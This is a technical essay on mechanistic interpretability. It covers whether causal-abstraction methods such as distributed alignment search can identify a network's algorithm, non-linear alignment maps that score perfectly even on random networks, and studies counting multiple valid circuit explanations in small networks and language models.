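The second assumption may look the least plausible, since many steps in a network seem to discard information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extend it from random weights to trained transformers. They prove that, with probability one, different prompts still have different hidden states after any finite number of gradient descent steps of ordinary size. The proof treats the network as a smooth function of its weights. For any two prompts, the weights that make their hidden states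 coincide form a set of zero volume, and training does not move a set of weights with positive volume into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts that shared a state. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

#### The construction in the toy network

The toy network for "and" is small enough to show how the proof works. One algorithm for "and" uses a single intermediate variable E, which is true if the two inputs are equal, and answers true if both E and the first input are true. This gives the right answer for all four input pairs, although the network only adds its two neurons and compares the total with 1.8.

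No rotation aligns this algorithm with the network. Let the base be (1,0) and the source (0,0). E is true on the source, and the base's first input is true, so the algorithm outputs true after the swap. The network's output is at most -0.45, which means false, whichever direction is swapped.

An unrestricted map can make the algorithm fit. For example, if the hidden states for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are numbered 1 to 4, the map can send state 1 to the coordinates (1,1), state 2 to (2,2) and so on. The first coordinate is reserved for E, and a table reads 1 and 4 as true and 2 and 3 as false.

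A swap combines the source's number with the base's number. Of the 16 combinations, four belong to natural states, and the inverse map must return those states. The other 12 are new. For each of them, look up the algorithm's answer, pick an unused hidden state from which the network gives that answer, and let the inverse map return it:

| Source | Base | Coordinates after the swap | Algorithm's answer | State chosen for the inverse | Network's output |
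|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0) | (1,3) | true | (1, 1) | 0.2 (true) |
| (0,1) | (1,1) | (2,4) | false | (0.5, 0.5) | -0.8 (false) |

After the other ten choices, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%, but the answers come from the table inside the inverse map. The network only turns each chosen vector into the answer that vector was chosen to produce.

The general proof uses the same idea for infinitely many inputs. It gives every natural state a different value on every coordinate, so each coordinate alone identifies the input. There are always enough states for the swaps, because a network's output changes continuously, so a small region around any suitable state gives the same answer. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the spare coordinates to carry forward the input and any values swapped earlier.

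If researchers allow every invertible map, a perfect IIA is not evidence for one algorithm over another, but if they allow only rotations, they assume, perhaps without justification, that the network stores its variables in linear subspaces. Sutter's team calls this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

### Perfect scores in networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether gradient descent can find one, the same team repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with increasingly powerful maps. The most powerful were *reversible residual networks*, small neural networks that can be run backwards exactly and made more complex by adding layers or neurons. The team measured the IIA on new pairs of inputs.

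When the maps were limited to rotations, the two equality relations could no longer be found by layer 3, as in the original study of distributed alignment search (DAS). With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in all three layers. The layers in which a variable can be found therefore depend on which maps one allows.

The researchers also trained maps on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% at layer 1, where chance is about 50%. As the researchers trained the network itself, simpler maps gradually reached a similar IIA.

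Networks with random weights violate the theorem's fifth assumption, but that assumption only concerns runs without a swap, and every test in these experiments included a swap.

#### Random language models

The second task, which Makelov and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, was to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. The algorithm's variable records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the pair, and switching its value should change the answer to the other name.

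The researchers used four Pythia language models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet at every size, a reversible network used as the map reached perfect IIA when the model's weights were random. It also aligned the algorithm with the two trained models that had failed to learn the task, although less accurately. The researchers suggest that late in training the hidden states of these small models come to point in similar directions, which makes it harder for a map to extract the necessary information.

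The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training. An eight-layer map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, even before the first step, so its IIA could not be used to tell when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. The IIA of a rotation roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

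The researchers tried five other training runs of the same model and could not find a good map for one of them. They attributed this to poor training of the map, which they had not tuned for each run.

#### An algorithm that stayed at chance

In the hierarchical equality task, IIA stayed near 50% for the algorithm that carries the first object's identity forward, whether the map used individual neurons, rotations or even powerful reversible networks. The theorem nevertheless implies that a perfect map should exist.

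The network might have lost the object's identity, which would violate the second assumption. To check this, the researchers computed hidden states for 1.28 million inputs and found no two equal. They also found that the map got over 99% of its own training pairs right when trained on 1,000 pairs, but no more than 55% when trained on 1.28 million. They concluded that the reversible network was too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

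The distances between hidden states suggest why this function is so complicated. At layer 3, the closest states with the same two equality relations were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest states that differed in a relation were about 0.015 apart, or about 45 times as far. For the raw inputs, the ratio was about two. The network had moved inputs with the same relations close together, so a map had to distinguish states that were very close to each other to recover the object.

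This failure limits what the experiments show. A map of fixed size still did better on the relations, which the trained network separates clearly, than on the identity of the object, which the network nearly erases. Non-linear maps are completely uninformative only when they are large enough for the task, and nobody knows in advance how large that is.

### Why not simply insist on rotations?

Restricting the alignment map to rotations prevents it from containing a table of answers, but rotations miss variables that a network stores in a non-linear way.

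Róbert Csordás and colleagues found such storage in small recurrent networks that they had trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector recorded which symbol it stood for, and its length recorded the symbol's position in the sequence. In a simplified version with two symbols, A adds to the first number and B to the second. The first position contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.1:

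| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1.0, 0.1) |
| B, A | (0.1, 1.0) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

All four states lie on one line. Suppose the base is "A, B" and the source is "B, A". Swapping only the second symbol should produce "A, A". With a rotation, a swap never moves the base away from the source, but the state for "A, A" lies on the opposite side of "A, B" from the source, so no choice of axes will work. A map that separated the digits before and after the decimal point could make the swap easily, and it would describe how the network stores the sequence.

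Researchers disagree about whether large language models store variables like this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* lists several findings as strong evidence that they do, including days of the week that lie on a circle and numbers on a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

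Part of the disagreement is about the word "linear". A circle needs a plane rather than a single direction, and a rotation can expose that plane so that researchers can swap both of its coordinates together. The eight-dimensional subspaces for months in Llama worked this way. Circles are therefore a reason to allow larger subspaces, while the recurrent networks are a reason to allow other kinds of map.

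Non-linear methods score higher on some benchmarks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the MIB benchmark, in which one team added non-linear steps to DAS. The table gives the average IIA across layers in Llama-3.1, in percent. The simpler variant applies one fixed non-linear function, and the fuller variant adds a small neural network.

| Variable | DAS | Simpler variant | Fuller variant |
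|---|---|---|---|
| a city's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| a city's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| a city's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| position of the right answer | 77 | not submitted | 81 |
| letter of the right answer | 94 | not submitted | 95 |
| carry in addition | 54 | 53 | not submitted |

The gain is up to 12 points for facts about cities, but there is no gain for the carry. The team used the extra neural network only while training the map, and it did not improve on the simpler variant for the city facts. Even so, the organisers caution that the method may have learned the variables itself, and they ask for more controls to show that the variables are in the model.

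### Tests on new names and random networks

Sutter's team accepts that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data, or that the map would work on new inputs. They compare the map in the proof to an extreme form of overfitting. In the toy network, all 12 choices in the table are correct, but none would help with a fifth input.

New inputs should therefore expose a map that has merely memorised answers, but much depends on what is new about them. The perfect scores on random Pythia models came from new sentences containing names that had appeared in training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the rotation still had a fairly high IIA.

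The test with new names distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, but it cannot show which algorithm the trained network uses, because parasite features can also carry over to new words.

Random networks provide another test. Wu and colleagues used one to check Boundless DAS, and no map they found in it made the network distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The eight-layer maps for Pythia fail the same test when the names are familiar, which shows that they are too powerful for those inputs. But a random network only tests what a map can achieve without help from training. The maps that added seven to Llama's sums relied on what Llama had learned about numbers, so a random network would be a poor test for them. A made-up variable in the trained network is the better control in such cases.

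### Charging for complexity

Researchers had a similar debate about probes. If a complicated probe predicts a variable better than a simple one, it may have found information that the simple probe missed, or it may have learned the variable by itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reviews several proposals from this debate:

- John Hewitt and Percy Liang measured how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, so that researchers could take this ability into account.
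- Tiago Pimentel and colleagues reported accuracy together with complexity, so that readers could see how much each improvement cost.
- Elena Voita and Ivan Titov counted the bits needed to describe the labels with the probe's help, which penalises a probe that needs a long description of its own.

The toy network shows why counting bits is attractive. A map built like the one in the proof needs a separate choice for every ordered pair of different inputs, which means 12 choices for four inputs and 999,000 for a thousand. The rotation that separates the toy network's two inputs needs only one angle, however many pairs one tests.

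These methods also make better use of the Pythia results. The eight-layer map's score stayed the same throughout training, but the number of layers a map needed for a perfect score fell from eight to one or two. That decline is evidence that training made the variable easier to reach, which could not be seen from any single score.

Nobody has found a principled way to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra layer, and the debate about probes never settled this either. Sutter's team recommends choosing case by case, with rotations where there is reason to expect linear storage and an explicit trade-off between accuracy and complexity elsewhere. They lean towards trusting the rotation for Pythia because its score follows the model's performance, but say they cannot justify this formally. The rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation may also have learned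 part of the task.

### The reply from causal abstraction's defenders

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, two of whose three authors had worked on DAS, accepts the theorem. It compares the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out any computation. But the paper exaggerates how hard the maps are to find when it says that even reversible networks could not learn them. Those networks failed for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they succeeded for the equality relations and the names.

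Their main reply is that causal abstraction is still useful despite the theorem. An experimenter can still use an unrestricted map to control the network as if it followed the algorithm. They are willing to call this "implementation" in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such implementation explains how the network works.

A circuit for hierarchical equality illustrates the difference. It stores two truth values, that of w = x and the final answer, and outputs the second. The standard algorithm also requires the truth value of y = z. A map can compute this value by checking whether the two stored values agree, because the final answer is true exactly when w = x and y = z have the same truth value.

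For the base (A, A, B, B), both stored values are true, so the map gives true for w = x and true for y = z. Suppose the value for w = x is then replaced with false from a source whose first two objects differ. To convert back to the circuit's values, the inverse map must compare false with true, and it stores the result, false, as the final answer. The circuit outputs false, as the algorithm predicts, but it only passes on the result of a comparison that the inverse map made. Many people would say that this circuit does not use the standard algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues trace that intuition to a sense of what makes a good explanation.

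They hold that a good explanation has to predict what a system will do in untested cases, including after further training. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing relations should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency. A map is likely to support such predictions if it relies on structures that the system uses, which gives them a reason to prefer linear maps, though they don't require linearity. They expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

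This reply gives researchers a reason to restrict the map, but no rule for choosing the restriction before the experiment. It also means that whether they accept a map depends on which new cases they try. The map for the random Pythia model passed on new sentences but failed on new names, so a researcher who tested only new sentences would have accepted it.

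## Whether more than one map can be correct

Limiting alignment maps to a class such as rotations rules out many but may leave several that pass every test. Programmers can also choose between abstraction functions, but only until they decide what clients can observe.

### How observers fix an abstraction function

In MIT's example, a string represents a set of characters and can be read in two ways. The set can contain the characters in the string, so "acgg" represents {a, c, g}. Alternatively, each pair of characters can mark the ends of a range, so "acgg" means "a to c" and "g to g" and represents {a, b, c, g}. If the invariant requires an even number of characters in alphabetical order, every valid string makes sense under both readings, so the form of the data and the invariant together do not determine the abstraction function.

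The code for the membership test determines which map is correct. In one of MIT's exercises, the test takes the characters of a string two at a time and returns true if the character in question lies between them. For "acgg", it returns true for b, which is right if each pair represents a range and wrong if each character represents only itself.

The same argument works for any representation of a set. Let lookup(c,x) be the code's answer when a client asks whether x is in the set that c represents. The obligation for observers is that lookup(c,x) is true exactly when x is in A(c). Since a set has no properties beyond its members, this leaves only one possibility:

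$$A(c) = \{\,x \mid \mathrm{lookup}(c,x) = \text{true}\,\}$$

Any two abstraction functions that satisfy the obligation therefore agree on every legitimate state. Their formulas may be very different, as set_tree and replay are for the tree with a log. They may also disagree on illegitimate states. For example, when the tree has 2 at the root and 3 as its left child, set_tree gives {2, 3}, while the formula above gives {2}.

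The formula always produces some set, but the other operations have to agree with it. In MIT's exercises, three programmers write different operations without agreeing on what the string means. One of them adds a character by appending it, so adding a to the empty string gives "a". The membership test reads the string as pairs of characters that mark ranges, so it finds no complete pair in "a" and returns false for a. The test is correct only if "a" represents the empty set, but adding a to an empty set should produce {a}. No abstraction function satisfies both requirements, so the combined code is wrong.

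The argument still works when a client needs further operations to tell two values apart. For example, if a stack's only observer returns its last element, the sequences (5, 7) and (3, 7) look the same until the client pops the 7. Suppose two functions A and B meet all of Hoare's obligations but give different values for a legitimate state c. If some series of operations and a final observer would distinguish those values, the code would have to return two different answers when it runs from c, which is impossible.

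### Values that no client can tell apart

Suppose the specification gives every set a colour, red or blue. An operation called "repaint" switches the colour, but no observer reports it. The code stores the colour as 0 or 1, and membership tests don't determine which number means red. If the specification says that new sets are red, the value stored for a new set must mean red, and the colour after that depends only on the number of repaints. But the same code would also satisfy a specification in which new sets are blue, and no client would notice the difference.

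A programmer could even leave the colour out of the code. Repainting would then do nothing, so a single concrete state would have to stand for both a red and a blue set, and no abstraction function could exist. Clients would still get the right answer to every query they can make. The abstraction function fails to exist because the specification distinguishes more values than clients can. Treating red and blue sets as equal, as Subrahmanyam's approach does, gives exactly one abstraction function.

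### Variables without observers of their own

A network's intermediate variable is more like the colour than like the set, because no operation returns its value. Researchers usually see it only through its effect on the final answer, so several algorithms can pass the same tests.

Consider a small network for "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

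The network outputs true when h₁ - 2h₂ is above 0.5. The second neuron, h₂, is 1 only if both inputs are true. One algorithm has a variable, mapped to the first neuron, for whether at least one input is true. Another has a variable for the number of true inputs and subtracts 2 from it if both are true. The table covers every state that can result from swapping values between real inputs.

| h₁ | h₂ | Score | Network | "At least one" algorithm | Counting algorithm |
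|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | true | true | true |
| 0 | 1 | -2 | false | false | false |
| 1 | 1 | -1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | false | false | false |

Both algorithms have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They differ on whether the first neuron distinguishes one true input from two, which can't be seen from the final answer. Comparing scores instead of answers would show a difference between 1 and 2, which favours counting. An additional observer can therefore narrow the choice for a network too, as addition problems did when researchers asked whether Llama stores a number or a month.

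The location of a variable can also be ambiguous. In the network that copies a number through three hidden units, two different directions passed every test. In BERT, the subspace that seemed to encode whether one word entails the other may have encoded the identities of the two words.

Part of this freedom is trivial. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) points out that distributed alignment search (DAS) can learn the rotated coordinates in any order. More generally, one can rotate the axes inside an aligned subspace without changing any swap. If W contains the directions that span the subspace and Q is such a rotation, the new directions are WQ, and

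$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\mathsf{T}} = W Q Q^{\mathsf{T}} W^{\mathsf{T}} = W W^{\mathsf{T}}$$

The swap depends on W only through this product. DAS can therefore identify at most a subspace, not particular axes within it.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) determined how many different explanations a single network can have, for networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logical functions such as XOR, and searched for explanations in two ways.

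The first search started with *circuits*, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. For each circuit, the researchers then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", by choosing a threshold that separates true from false. The gates had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs.

The second search starts with an algorithm, as DAS does, but does not rotate the hidden states. The researchers took logical formulas for the task, tried to match their intermediate variables to groups of neurons, and kept the mappings with an IIA of 100%. The table gives their counts, with medians for the networks in which they found at least one explanation.

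| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| one XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer | 85 circuits with 45,543 interpretations | 159 mappings for two algorithms |
| median with two neurons per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| median with five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping in the other search. The circuit-first medians are underestimates because the search had to skip the larger circuits.

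The tests still ruled out most candidate formulas in another XOR network, where Méloux and colleagues found a perfect mapping for only four of the 56 on their list. The number of explanations per function also fell as networks had to compute more functions at once, up to about four functions. The researchers had expected such networks to use their neurons more efficiently.

To see whether the problem disappears in larger networks, they trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

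#### Two kinds of disagreement

These totals include both important and unimportant differences. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in an XOR network. In half of them, the first neuron stands for "not both inputs are true" and the second for "neither input is true", and in the other half these meanings are swapped. Both readings fit because each neuron has three distinct activation levels, for zero, one and two true inputs, and a threshold can go on either side of the middle level.

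An interchange intervention would distinguish these readings. Suppose the base input is (0,1), and we replace only the first neuron's value with its value on the source input (0,0). If the neuron stands for "not both", it is true in both runs, so the answer should stay true. If it stands for "neither", it changes from false to true, so the answer should become false. These predictions differ, so at most one reading can be right. Both passed the circuit-first search because it checks gates only on ordinary inputs.

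Other interpretations on the list use the same thresholds for every neuron and differ only in the gate they assign to one second-layer neuron. The two gates give different results only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true, which is impossible because both inputs would have to be true and false at once. In both interpretations, the output also ignores this neuron, so they predict the same answer after every swap and can be treated as one.

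### When two interpretations count as the same

A general rule for merging interpretations could reduce such counts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the specifications for red and blue sets are equivalent, because any code that satisfies one also satisfies the other.

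To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. Let Π⁻¹(A) be the set of all implementations of A for which some alignment in the class Π exists. Two interpretations A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to ε if

$$d_H\big(\Pi_1^{-1}(A_1),\; \Pi_2^{-1}(A_2)\big) < \varepsilon$$

Here d_H is the *Hausdorff distance*, the largest distance from an implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other.

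The result depends on which alignments are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* implies that if all are allowed, nearly any network that solves the task implements any algorithm for it, so the definition of implementation no longer distinguishes between algorithms.

#### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. They make a variant of each of two networks by changing components that do not matter for the task. Then they check whether a network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can convert one set of hidden states into the other. If the two networks use the same algorithm, neither the variant nor the other network should be consistently more similar. The resulting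 score, *congruity*, is 1 if each is more similar half the time and 0 if the network's own variant always is.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two count or look for duplicates. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and one of the other two. The score therefore also reflects partial similarity, such as a shared sorting step.

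They then used GPT-2 and Pythia models that complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which fits those studies. But models in one family have similar designs and training data, which could make their hidden states similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Two Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with particular GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

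A high score does not identify the shared algorithm, but it could save work for researchers who already understand a small model and want to know whether the same explanation applies to a larger one.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) compares networks through interventions instead. It learns an alignment map for each network and copies the values in the aligned subspace from one network into another. If the second network behaves as predicted, the two subspaces are interchangeable for that task. This method is closer to what DAS tests, although parasite features could presumably make its results misleading too.

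### Whether several correct descriptions do harm

Some definitions of explanation make it hard for more than one explanation to be correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires an explanation to consist of real entities, to trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and to be falsifiable. If two algorithms assign different steps to the same neurons, at most one of them can describe the actual causal chain.

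*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". It argues that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes, and that no level of description is the only mechanistic one. This argument is a good reason to accept descriptions of both single neurons and whole layers. It doesn't resolve the conflicts Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and at the same level.

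Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. An explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. Physics has a precedent in Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would work for people who want only one, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more neuron.

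The comparison with physics suggests checking whether two descriptions predict the same result for every intervention. If they do, they are like two formulas for one abstraction function, and having both does no harm. If their predictions differ, at least one is wrong, and the way to resolve this is to run an experiment for which they predict different results. Having more than one map therefore does not by itself prevent explanation, but a perfect score on the tests so far does not show whether the maps would agree on every intervention.

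Maps to different subspaces, like the two directions in the copying network, can both be correct because they predict the results of different swaps. They conflict only if someone also claims to have found the subspace that the network normally uses.

#### Evidence from language models

Studies of language models have found some differences between circuits that are harmless and others that may matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" must continue a later "A B C" with D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but connections from one circuit helped with the other kind of token, and swapping hidden states between the two kinds worked. The same tests did detect a difference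 in small transformers that Makou and colleagues had trained to follow two different rules, which makes it more likely that the Pythia circuits were different samples of one mechanism.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as those that go from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. In three small language models, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their values from the first step's question. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that in 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to produce this preference.

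Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 cases where its preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so the separate subsets may be parts of one widely spread signal, with either part able to change a close decision.

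In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentences about two names, penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful but that none is *the* mechanism for the task.

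The circuits may be less different than their small overlap suggests. Chen and colleagues also found a chain of three connections that chose the right name in 86.7% of cases on its own. Removing these three from the circuits they had discovered lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing, so circuits with few connections in common can still depend on the same ones. But when they ran a separate search for each order of the names in the sentence, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three connections.
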